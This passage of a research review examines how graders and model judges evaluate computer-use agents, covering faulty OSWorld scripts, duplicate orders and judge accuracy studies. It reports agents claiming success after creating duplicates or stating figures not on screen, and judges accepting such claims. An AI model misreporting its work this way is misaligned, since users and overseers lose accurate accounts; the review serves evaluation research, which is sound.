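Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4o mini and may count much better, but a search of recent preprints found no direct test of how accurately newer judges count repeated actions. Such a test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could record runs with three, four, five and six effective clicks, add some lost clicks and corrections, and ask the judge for the final count as well as the verdict.

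### A grader that accepts any reduction

Some graders don't count actions and instead accept any change in the right direction. In another OSWorld task, a spreadsheet is zoomed in to 260%, and the user complains that the cells are too big to click and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". Epoch AI found that the grader only checks whether the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that clicks the wrong part of the zoom bar and ends up at 10% still passes. At that size the text would be unreadable, and the user would still struggle to click the right cell.

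The user didn't give a number, so requiring exactly 240% would be worse. It would reject 200%, which most people would probably accept. A better grader would accept a range, perhaps 100% to 250%. People could disagree about where the range should end, but almost any sensible range would exclude 10%.

### Orders and messages sent twice

AndroidWorld's script for the text-message task passes a run if it finds at least one matching message, so the run still passes if the agent taps send twice and the app sends both messages. A duplicate text is only a small annoyance for the recipient, but a duplicate order or bank transfer would be more serious.

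Agents often have an understandable reason to submit something again. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, describes a request that times out. The request may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded but not yet show the result. Retrying completes the task in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two.

Error pages cause the same problem. In *GEPA-Curator* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, one agent's guidance is to assume that a form submission has succeeded even if a 404 or 500 error page follows, and to check the result on another page, such as the list of groups. Checking is good advice on any website, but assuming success is not, because on other sites the same error may mean that the server saved nothing.

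Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents create duplicates. These agents called simulated services directly, without a screen, but the services did familiar things such as charging customers, sending emails and publishing posts. The experiment deliberately disrupted some requests, and the grader counted the completed actions in a ledger. The results for the strongest models, which had instructions to do everything exactly once, depended on the type of disruption:

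- When the service carried out the request but its reply got lost, the agents created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. They usually checked for the result before trying again.
- When the original request was still on its way, they created duplicates in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and tried again, and then the original request arrived.
- When the network delivered a request twice, there were duplicates in 74% of runs, even though the agent may have sent it only once.

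In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A judge that relies on the final message would therefore miss most duplicates. A judge that counts the orders can also miss a duplicate if it counts them too early. Li's experiment lets all outstanding requests finish before grading, which is a sensible rule for GUI benchmarks too.

A judge that counts submissions instead of orders can make the opposite error. Some services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with a request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original result without repeating the action. When every service in Li's experiment accepted such keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In a web shop that works this way, two clicks on "Place order" may create only one order, so a judge that rejected the run because of the second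 click would be wrong.

Duplicates are less common if the agent can see what it has already done. The first version of *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) reported that GUI agents often saved a record twice after a mid-job crash. One model did so in 10 of 16 runs and another in 11 of 16. Abrich's company makes a tool meant to prevent this, and there were no duplicates in the runs that used it.

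The second version retracts the comparison. The agents without the tool had received only the page's links and form controls, not its text, so they often couldn't see the record they had saved. Abrich repeated the test with one of the models, giving every agent the page text, and found no duplicates in 32 runs with or without the tool. Each record had a unique reference code, which made it easy to recognise. Such a code should also help a judge, because two records with the same reference are almost certainly duplicates, while two orders for the same cereal could be a mistake or two separate purchases.

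### When an extra click is harmless

The annotators for *CUARewardBench* looked for harmful side effects, but they did not fail a run for harmless redundant actions, such as extra clicks on the desktop. This is a good rule for most tasks, because a user who wanted express delivery doesn't care whether the agent selected it once or twice.

The annotators also rated individual steps as correct if they made success more likely and incorrect if they made it less likely. A redundant step leaves the chance of success unchanged. The researchers left most redundant steps out of the benchmark because these steps do much less harm than incorrect ones and are harder to identify reliably. A judge that penalises every extra click would have to identify them anyway, for little benefit.

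It is less clear how to treat an agent that repeats an action and then undoes it. *CUARewardBench* looks at the final state, so an agent that adds six boxes to the cart and removes one should pass. Li is stricter and counts any extra execution as a duplicate, even if the agent later reverses it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged".

Each standard suits different actions. A cart is private and easy to change, so only its final contents matter. A second payment may leave the customer short of money until the refund arrives, and an email can't be taken back once the recipient has read it. A judge should therefore apply the stricter standard to payments, messages and public posts. To do so, it needs a history of the agent's actions, because the final state may no longer contain the cancelled order.

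### Checking the result

For a counter or a toggle, the judge should read the resulting value. *OS-Themis* (2026), which presents a model judge for GUI agents, tells its verifier to look for concrete signs such as a switch's position, a changed number of items in a list or an updated field. The verifier may use the agent's reasoning to understand its intent, but not as proof of success.

The check has to read the current value. Midscene found that the check for the five-click task could read an outdated accessibility tree and miss the success message, so it made the check retry. Repeating a read is safe because, unlike repeating the agent's click, it doesn't change anything.

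For orders, posts and messages, the judge should count the records instead of just checking that one exists. The expected number is

records at the start + records the user asked for

One AndroidWorld task asks the agent to resend a message the user has just sent. The phone should end up with two matching messages, but one is already there, so a check for a single match would accept an agent that did nothing. Other tasks ask the agent to delete all but one of several identical expenses. If there are three copies at the start, the agent must delete exactly two, because a third deletion would leave none.

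A judge also needs to know what was in a shopping cart at the start. If the cart already contained one box of cereal and the user asked for two more, the right total is three, but a judge given only the request and the final cart would accept two. Checking only counts can also miss errors that cancel out, such as one wrong deletion and one wrong addition. A full comparison of the database would catch them.

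| Task | Check that can mislead | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a quantity from 1 to 5 | Five clicks in the log | A quantity of 5 after the page has settled |
| Turn on Wi-Fi | One tap on the switch | The system's Wi-Fi setting |
| Zoom out a little | A lower zoom level | A zoom level within a sensible range |
| Send one message | At least one matching message | Exactly one more matching message than at the start |
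| Click a button exactly five times | Five clicks in the log | Five events in the page's own record |

A developer can test whether a grader detects repetition by repeating the last important action of a successful run. The grader should reject the run if the repeat places a second order or flips a toggle back, but accept it if the repeat only clicks an option that is already selected. The developer can also remove one click from a run that needs several, to test whether the grader detects too few repetitions.

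When a page keeps no record of clicks, a judge may be unable to tell whether all five clicks on a button registered. The *OS-Themis* verifier can return "uncertain" and state what evidence is missing. This is more useful than a guess because the developer can then add a counter to the page or leave the run out of the training data.

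## How often judges err when people check them

To learn how often judges give wrong verdicts, people have to check a whole benchmark or a large set of runs. Researchers have done this for both script graders and model judges, with very different results.

### Faults in OSWorld's script graders

Before releasing OSWorld in April 2024, XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Over the next 15 months, users found about 300 problems. About ten people spent roughly two months on repairs, which the lab released in July 2025. The lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

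Many of the repairs stopped graders from rejecting correct work:

- Spreadsheet graders now ignore formatting that doesn't affect the content, such as a "$" sign in a currency field.
- Text comparisons distinguish between answers where upper and lower case matter and answers where they don't.
- Colour checks accept a range of shades, because "green" could mean light or dark green.
- Some tasks have several accepted solutions. One asks the agent to join two CSV files but doesn't mention the header rows, so any valid way of joining them gets full marks. Another asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the empty line between them may now have either spacing.

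The lab was sometimes wrong about which tasks were possible. It marked changing the background of the code editor VS Code as infeasible, so agents were supposed to give up, but an extension makes the change possible. Other tasks broke because websites changed. For example, speedtest.net removed the CSV export that one task needed.

These repairs don't show how often judges err. The 300 problems include faulty instructions, blocked websites and slow virtual machines as well as bad graders, and several may concern the same task. They also include only the problems that people reported. Developers have more reason to look for and report errors that fail their agents than errors that pass them, so the reports probably undercount false successes.

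Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark more systematically after its repair in July 2025. One reviewer inspected all 361 tasks in the current version, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. They concluded that about 10% of the tasks, or some 36, have errors serious enough to make them invalid.

In one faulty task, the agent must find rental cars at Boston's Logan airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", sorted by number of seats. The grader also requires a time of 12 pm on both days, which the user never mentioned, so it fails an agent that picks the right dates but leaves another time in place. In a second task, the grader's reference answer is a median price of 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Other checks are too loose, such as the one that accepts any reduction in a spreadsheet's zoom level.

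The effect on scores depends on whether the faulty graders reject successful runs or accept failed ones. If all 36 rejected every run, a perfect agent would score 90%. If they all accepted every run, an agent that did nothing would score 10%. The actual effect is between these extremes, but the faulty tasks could easily account for a difference of a few points between two very good agents.

### Instructions that don't match the grader

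A grader can also check for something the user didn't clearly ask for. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two slides, several boxes form a group, so it is also unclear which one is first. One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other found the intended reading, which was to align the text in the top box.

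Epoch AI notes that people solved 72% of the original tasks, which it takes as a sign that ambiguity affects at most 28%. The true share could be higher, because people can guess correctly when an instruction is unclear, as the second reviewer did.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested how much unclear instructions matter. They gave GPT-5 each OSWorld instruction and its grader's code, and asked it to add only the details that the grader checks. Three agents then attempted every task three times with the original instruction and three times with the new one.

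| Agent's model | Success rate, original | Success rate, clarified | Solved all three times, original | Solved all three times, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Some of these gains come from new wording that works around grader errors. In one task, the user wants the addresses of five self-service visa machines in Shenzhen, but the grader fails any document that doesn't contain exactly three items. After GPT-5 changed "5" to "three" in the instruction, the agent passed all three runs instead of none.

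In another task, the user wants to switch off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude switched off the setting with that name but was marked as failing, because the grader checks how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. This also looks like a false failure, since Claude's reading was the more natural one.

In other cases the request is ambiguous, and neither the grader nor the agent that fails is clearly wrong. A user who asks for Times New Roman as "the default Font" might mean in the open document or in all future documents, but the grader accepts only the second reading. A request to "add a note" to a slide could mean a comment or the speaker notes.

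The gains in the table don't measure only false failures, because a clearer instruction can also make a task easier. One task originally just asked the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun's Google Scholar entry to a table. The new version gave the address of his profile, listed the columns and explained which publication to use. Agents had previously got stuck searching the web, a real failure that the new wording helped them avoid.

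Rewriting the instructions also introduced mistakes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues corrected 25 of the 361 new versions by hand, because 20 had become impossible and five too easy. In one, GPT-5 changed a request for a brighter picture into a request for a darker one, apparently because the grader's function had "brightness_decrease" in its name.

### Web agents in 2025

Reviewing tasks shows which graders are faulty, but the number of wrong verdicts also depends on what agents do, so *AgentRewardBench*, released in April 2025, measures errors on real runs. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks, and six experts decided which had succeeded. The experts could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough. A second expert also judged one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time.

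The benchmarks' own script graders and the model judges made opposite kinds of errors:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, the model judge with the highest precision | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, the model judge with the highest recall | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, the model judge with the lowest precision | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The scripts rejected 44% of the successful runs, some for reasons as minor as the agent putting "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence. No model judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted had failed.

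These errors distort the agents' scores. The next table gives the success rates on WebArena as measured by the experts, a GPT-4o judge and the scripts.

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overrates every agent, while the scripts underrate them all. Both rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts rated GPT-4o nine points higher. The percentages imply about 78 runs per agent, so GPT-4o is only three runs behind in the scripts' ranking. The judge overrates Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and GPT-4o by eight, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct its errors.

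Some of the judge's errors came from trusting the agent. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it in its reasoning as the right one, and the judge accepted that description. In another run, the user asked for the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent found the time but then reported that the task was impossible. The judge identified the time on the screen and accepted the run, although the user never got an answer.

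Model judges were even worse at noticing side effects, such as buying something the user didn't want. In tests with GPT-4o mini as the judge, experts found side effects in only about 7% of the runs it flagged for them. It also missed between a quarter and two thirds of the runs that did have side effects, depending on its input.

### Desktop agents and the wording of the prompt

*CUARewardBench*, from October 2025, moved the test to desktop software. It has 272 human-labeled OSWorld runs, 139 of them successes. The Youtu-Agent Team left out runs of 25 steps or more, tasks that no agent had solved, and tasks that nearly all agents had solved. The team then tested seven freely available models as judges.

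The best was GLM-4.5V-106B, which was right about 80% of the time with either of two prompts. One prompt asks only whether the run succeeded. The other also tells the judge to look for redundant steps, find the first mistake and suggest better actions. The published rates imply the following numbers of errors:

| Prompt | Failed runs accepted (of 133) | Good runs rejected (of 139) |
|---|---|---|
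| Decide whether the run succeeded | 39 | 10 |
| Also look for mistakes and redundant steps | 22 | 32 |

The same model leans towards false successes with one prompt and false failures with the other, so calling it lenient or strict is only accurate for a given prompt. A judge that has to list mistakes will usually find some and may then fail a run for a detour that didn't affect the result.

The team sorted 53 of this judge's errors, all made with the stricter prompt, by cause:

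| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | The judge saw that the agent had correctly set a comma as the decimal separator, then argued itself out of that conclusion |
| Reading the screen | 16 | The agent crossed out a line of text except for the last few characters, and the judge didn't notice |
| Understanding the action | 9 | The judge missed the agent's click on OK |
| Missing knowledge | 8 | The user wanted larger text, the agent magnified the whole screen, and the judge didn't know that Ubuntu has separate settings for these |
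| Missing evidence | 1 | The agent compressed a picture to under 600 KB in GIMP, but no screenshot showed the file size |

Only the GIMP error was unavoidable for a judge that works from screenshots. In the other 52 errors, the team thought the judge had misread or misjudged the evidence, or lacked the knowledge to interpret it. Better models should remove many of these errors without access to the computer's files. But the breakdown covers only one judge and short runs, and evidence is more likely to disappear from view in longer runs.

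### 27 judges on 1,019 runs

The largest of these tests is *OSReward*, from July 2026. Sun and colleagues made new runs instead of reusing old ones, so that flaws in existing benchmarks would not look like errors by the judges. They took the following steps:

1. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions for websites, Android, Windows and Ubuntu. Other annotators removed unclear or impossible ones, which left about 800.
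2. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models carried out the tasks, in up to 100 steps.
3. A filter removed runs that had failed because of network faults, frozen programs or blocked websites. This left 1,128.
4. Three people independently studied every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning in each run, chose a verdict and wrote down why.
5. Where the three disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and made the decision. They also discarded 109 runs with other problems.

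This took about 800 hours and produced 440 successes and 579 failures. The runs were hard to judge. In their first verdicts, all three annotators agreed on only 75% of the runs, and any two agreed on 83.3% on average, which gives a kappa of about 0.66. Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" version of a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.797. If the reviewers had always sided with the majority, a single annotator would have matched the final verdict in roughly 92% of runs.

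The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched it in 89.7% of cases, so it probably did almost as well as a single human annotator. Most of the 27 judges did worse. The table shows six of them.

| Judge | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted | Good runs rejected | Accuracy on the hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 67.3% |
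| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 18.2% | 4.3% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 31.1% |

GPT-4o's rates in *OSReward* imply a precision of about 70%, almost the same as in *AgentRewardBench*. Claude Opus 4.8's rates imply about 86%. The two benchmarks use different runs and prompts, but *OSReward* uses the same ones for both judges, so Claude's higher precision comes from the model. Developers have released stronger models since July, and these may do better.

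Most of the judges erred towards accepting failed runs. Across all judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, partly because the benchmark contains more failures than successes. Claude Opus 4.8 showed little bias either way, accepting 11.1% of failed runs and rejecting 8.9% of successful ones. The weaker judges leaned more towards acceptance. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, accepted more than half of the failed runs and almost never rejected a successful one.

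Sun and colleagues also had a model sort the errors by type, and people then checked its labels. In about two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a run in which the agent had stopped before finishing the task. They write that this was the most common error for every judge and made up at least 48% of its mistakes. That fits the field as a whole but can't be true of GPT-5.2, whose rates imply about 119 wrongly rejected runs and only 45 wrongly accepted ones.

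Training can make a small judge model less lenient. Sun and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on nearly 100,000 examples in which several strong judges had agreed on the verdict, then trained it further on false successes. The share of failed runs it accepted fell from 40% to 14%, while the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 1% to 13%. Its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%. Judging the whole benchmark cost $1.36, compared with about $86 for Claude Opus 4.8. The price difference matters when training agents, because an agent may need tens of thousands of verdicts and developers are tempted to use a cheap, lenient judge.

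### The hard subset

*OSReward* includes a subset of 284 difficult runs, mostly ones that annotators had disagreed on. Many are failures that look like completed tasks, and others are successes that reached the goal in an unusual way. Senior reviewers rechecked 373 candidates for this subset and found that 18, or about 5%, had the wrong label, which suggests that a few errors may also remain in the rest of the benchmark.

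No judge reached 70% accuracy on these runs, and the average was 52%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, the same as a judge that rejected every run would have scored, because about 70% of the runs are failures. Claude was still far more useful than such a judge because it recognised about 70% of both the successes and the failures. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted almost every run and caught only three of the 198 failures.

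These figures are a poor guide to how often judges err in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose difficult runs and raised the share of failures. They are more relevant to reinforcement learning. When a judge supplies the rewards, the agent is rewarded for failures that the judge accepts, so its failures could come to resemble the hard subset more than the full benchmark.

Judges did worst on Windows and best on phones. They were also worse at detecting failures caused by misreading the screen or clicking in the wrong place than failures caused by a bad plan. A bad plan is usually visible in the agent's written reasoning, but an agent that misreads a number will report the wrong number as if it were correct.

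### Do judges read the screen or the agent's account?

To find out what judges rely on, Sun and colleagues changed parts of the usual input (five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions) and compared the verdicts.

| Change | Average loss of accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the reasoning and the actions | 7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove the reasoning but keep the actions | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
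| Choose different screenshots or remove the click markers | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Keep the input but add randomness to the judge's output | Almost none | 6–9% |

The last row shows how often a judge's verdict changes by chance. Choosing different screenshots changed verdicts no more often than that. Varying the number of screenshots from one to 16 moved each judge's accuracy by only two or three points, in no consistent direction. Removing the text had a much larger effect, especially on websites, where the words the agent typed may not appear in the last few screenshots.

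Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, which explains why they accept failed runs that end with a confident claim of success. This explanation is plausible and fits the errors in *AgentRewardBench*, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. Most of the loss came from removing the actions along with the reasoning, and a list of actions is a record of what the agent tried to do, not a claim that it worked. The experiment also never removed all the screenshots. A more direct test would change only the agent's last message, for example from "I saved the file" to "I could not save the file".

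The judges in *OSReward* were already given the actions as text, so the result for click markers doesn't contradict the advice in *CUARewardBench* to add them.

Longer reasoning helped judges a little, adding 2.8 points for the weakest model in the comparison and 0.4 for the strongest.

### When judges and scripts disagree

Sun and colleagues also ran their judges on OSWorld, WebArena and AndroidWorld and compared the verdicts with those of the benchmarks' grading scripts. Agreement came close to 90% on AndroidWorld. On OSWorld, even the best judges disagreed with the scripts on roughly a quarter of the runs. In 88% of the OSWorld disagreements, the judge accepted a run that the script rejected.

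Sun and colleagues count these as false positives by the judges. Some surely are, but the scripts also reject good runs, as the repairs to OSWorld and the 44% in *AgentRewardBench* show. In the visa task, a judge that accepted five correct addresses would count as wrong. Faulty tasks could explain part of the gap, but they can't easily explain all of it if only about 10% of tasks are invalid. Unless people examine the disputed runs, we can't tell how many of the disagreements are the judges' errors.

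The judges disagreed with the scripts more often on longer runs. Beyond 16 steps, agreement fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of runs rejected by the scripts that the judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges' reliance on the last five screenshots, which can't confirm everything that happened in a long run. That may be right, but in their other test, up to 16 screenshots worked no better than five. Longer tasks also have more requirements, and a judge can overlook one however many screenshots it has.

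### Why some judges appear far more accurate

Researchers who build a new benchmark often check their own judge on a sample of its runs, and the results tend to look better. For example, the judge in *WindowsWorld* had a kappa of 0.83 on the final results of 100 tasks and 0.87 on 518 intermediate checkpoints. Li and colleagues, who used the model Qwen3-VL-Plus, call this "near-human reliability".

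Kappa can also be worked out for the other desktop results from their published error rates:

| Benchmark | Judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| WindowsWorld, final results | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.83 |
| OSReward, all runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.79 |
| OSReward, all runs | Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.50 |
| OSReward, hard subset | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35 |
| CUARewardBench, simpler prompt | GLM-4.5V-106B | 0.64 |

The judge in WindowsWorld has a higher kappa than the best judge in *OSReward*, and a much higher one than another model from its own family. It also agreed with people more closely than *OSReward*'s annotators agreed with one another. This is probably because the runs in WindowsWorld were easier to judge, not because its judge is better than a person.

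Runs in WindowsWorld were probably easier to judge than those in OSReward. The best agent on WindowsWorld completed only about 20% of the tasks, and agents often got stuck early in the harder ones. A run that stops after the first of five subgoals is easy to reject. In OSReward, 43% of the runs succeeded, and many of the failures came close to succeeding. Both benchmarks removed ambiguous instructions beforehand, so task clarity probably explains less of the difference in how often the judges erred.

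The sample is also small. If 20 of the 100 runs succeeded, a kappa of 0.83 would mean the judge and the annotators disagreed on about five or six runs. A few more disagreements would lower kappa noticeably.

The judges also receive different information. For the intermediate score, the judge in WindowsWorld answers narrow questions about a series of checkpoints, such as whether a certain file is open. People have checked that each checkpoint is necessary for the task. The judges in OSReward receive only the instruction and must work out what success requires. If most errors come from overlooking an unfinished part of the task, a list of the parts should prevent many of them. This may be why agreement in WindowsWorld was slightly higher on the checkpoints than on the final results.

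*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies even more heavily on a judge in its own environment. Its system creates tasks for 16 desktop programs, and an agent briefly tries each task to check that it is possible, clear and not already done. This screening should make the runs easier to judge. GPT-5.4 scores the attempts, and those scoring at least 0.75 become training data. GPT-5.4 also scores the trained agent on 160 new tasks, where the agent gained 39.3 points.

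Because GPT-5.4 judges both the training data and the test, any kind of failure it tends to accept can enter the training data, where the agent learns to imitate it, and then be accepted again in the test. In *OSReward*, GPT-5.4 accepted 13% of failed runs, though it may do better on the screened tasks. The agent also scored 16.8 points higher on OSWorld, which other researchers built, than it did using only the graphical interface. Much of the improvement is therefore probably real, but a check by people or a different judge would show how much.

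### What the labels can't reveal

None of these studies gives separate error rates for unsaved edits, answer formats or repeated actions. The largest category in *OSReward*, unfinished tasks, could include runs where the agent never saved a document, never submitted a form or clicked a button four times instead of five. XLANG Lab lists currency signs and letter case among its repairs but doesn't count how many verdicts they affected. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11% of failed runs, but the rate for unsaved documents alone may differ.

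The true figure for unsaved documents could well be higher, because people miss errors too. The annotators for *OSReward* had tried out the programs beforehand, but they judged each run from a recording. If a document looked right and nothing on the screen showed that it was unsaved, the annotators and the judge could both accept the run, and the benchmark would count the judge's verdict as correct. The experts for *AgentRewardBench* could open the website when they had doubts, but they might not have doubted a convincing screenshot. To measure such errors, researchers would have to keep the files and databases from each run and have people check those as well.

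## Judges that gather better evidence

A judge may accept an unsubmitted form because it overlooked a screenshot showing the Submit button still unclicked. Choosing and reading the screenshots more carefully can prevent that mistake. If no screenshot shows what happened, the judge needs another source of evidence, such as the live computer. Researchers have built judges for both situations. They have also combined several judges, or paired judges with scripts.

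### A separate search for each requirement

Microsoft's Universal Verifier judges web tasks from the recorded run alone. In one example from Rosset and colleagues, the user wants the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health, bought on Amazon. The verifier goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, from the instruction alone. Here the agent has to identify the face wash, find it on Amazon and take the purchase as far as it may go without further permission.
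2. It scores the rubric using only the text of the agent's actions.
3. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the best few for each.
4. It notes what those screenshots show about each criterion.
5. It scores the rubric again with this evidence. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot counts.
6. It looks for anything the agent did that the user didn't ask for.
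7. It gives a score for the process and a separate verdict on the outcome.

The verifier writes the rubric before it receives the run because an earlier version that wrote and scored the rubric together tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. Models also invent requirements. When a user asked for a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers, an early rubric also included criteria for ticket information and links. The run failed with a score of 5 out of 9, but passed with 5 out of 6 without the invented criteria. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics.

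Choosing screenshots separately for each criterion helps in long runs. The verifier can use an early screenshot to check that the agent sorted the products by price and a late one to check the checkout. If two screenshots are equally relevant, it uses the later one, which is more likely to show the current state.

Scoring twice helps to expose unsupported claims. The first score depends on the agent's text, so a much lower second score suggests that the agent claimed something it didn't see. In one run, an agent summarised a research paper and reported an improvement of 6.2%, but the abstract on the screen gave 2.8%.

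The search for side effects has to be separate because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. One user only wanted to compare the shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, but the agent put the sensor in the cart. A rubric about delivery times and prices would have missed this.

The process score is

process score = points earned / points available

and it counts only the criteria that apply. If a user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight and no direct flight exists, the price criterion drops out. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it can't pass may get a full process score, although the outcome is a failure. A developer can then see that the agent did nothing wrong, while the success rate still reflects what the user received.

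This design can catch unsubmitted forms, missing filters and unwanted items in a cart, as long as they appear in a screenshot. It should also reduce false failures over answer formats, because the verifier is meant to accept small differences such as $5.95 rounded to $6. The design can't detect an unsaved document that looks the same as a saved one, or tell whether five clicks registered if the page never changed.

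### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 labelled runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their own experts labelled 140 of these. The table compares the verifier with WebVoyager's evaluator and WebJudge on those 140 runs, with results grouped by the model each judge used.

| Model | Judge | Failed runs accepted | Good runs rejected | Kappa |
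|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

With each model, the Universal Verifier accepted fewer failed runs and rejected fewer successful ones than the other judges did, so its design helps. The model also matters. The verifier accepted more than a third of failed runs with GPT-4o and almost none with GPT-5.2, but with GPT-5.2 it rejected about a third of successful runs.

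These results probably make the verifier look slightly better than it is. The verifier's main author refined it over 32 experiments, measuring agreement on the same 140 runs. The published rates also imply only about 59 failures, so a false-success rate of 1% corresponds to less than one run.

The other 106 runs are a better test in that respect, because outside annotators labelled them. On these runs, the Universal Verifier accepted 8% of failed runs, compared with 60% for WebVoyager and 40% for WebJudge in their usual versions. Its kappa was 0.58, compared with 0.13 for WebVoyager and 0.26 for WebJudge. But the annotators labelled the runs after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning, which favours it over the other two.

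The annotators had also judged the runs beforehand. Against those earlier labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs that people had considered successful. Annotators later changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them to a failure that the verifier had identified. Some changes were well founded. For example, an agent looking for the cheapest suitable Porsche had set all the right filters but overlooked a cheaper car in the results, and an annotator had missed it too. In other cases, people may have deferred to a detailed explanation.

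Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, but this doesn't hold for the labels given beforehand, on which the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.57. The verifier is strict and notices details people miss, and it may also fail runs that most users would accept.

Another way to handle long recordings is to divide them. *GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of the actions to split each run into subtasks, judges each subtask from its own screenshots, and then combines the results. On 932 runs from an e-commerce company, WebJudge's accuracy fell from 92.9% for runs of under 10 steps to 75.0% for runs of 50 to 80 steps, while *GUIDE*'s stayed between 93% and 98%. One possible weakness is that the subtasks are based on what the agent did. If the agent never tried to submit a form, no subtask covers the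 submission, and the model that combines the results has to detect the omission. A rubric based on the user's request would list the submission from the start.

### Inspecting the live machine

Cui and colleagues built VAGEN, an interactive judge that uses the recording first and the machine only if necessary. Before it begins, a model summarises each step of the run and removes the agent's plans and intentions, which may contain mistakes. VAGEN then works in three stages:

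1. It reads the summary and looks at the last screenshot.
2. If these don't settle the matter, it calls up earlier screenshots.
3. If it still can't decide, it inspects the machine with shell commands, Python code, or the mouse and keyboard. On phones it has only the touchscreen controls.

It stops as soon as it has enough evidence, then gives a verdict and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.

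In one OSWorld task, the user asked the agent to turn on Do Not Disturb in Ubuntu. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed. The agent reported success, although no screenshot showed whether the setting had changed.

VAGEN couldn't tell from the screenshots before and after the click whether the run had succeeded, and a judge with only the recording would have had to guess. VAGEN then took a new screenshot and saw a notification on the desktop, which made success less likely but didn't rule it out. After first opening the wrong menu, it opened the notification panel, where the switch was still off. It confirmed this with shell commands and rejected the run with high confidence.

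The next table compares VAGEN with two other judges on 361 runs from the revised OSWorld benchmark. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5. FullTrajEval receives the full list of actions and the last 15 screenshots. ProRe also inspects the machine, but the model that plans its checks can't see the machine or the full recording. The error counts were calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted (of about 125) | Good runs rejected (of about 236) |
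|---|---|---|---|
| FullTrajEval | 84.7% | 30 | 25 |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 24 | 22 |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 14 | 11 |

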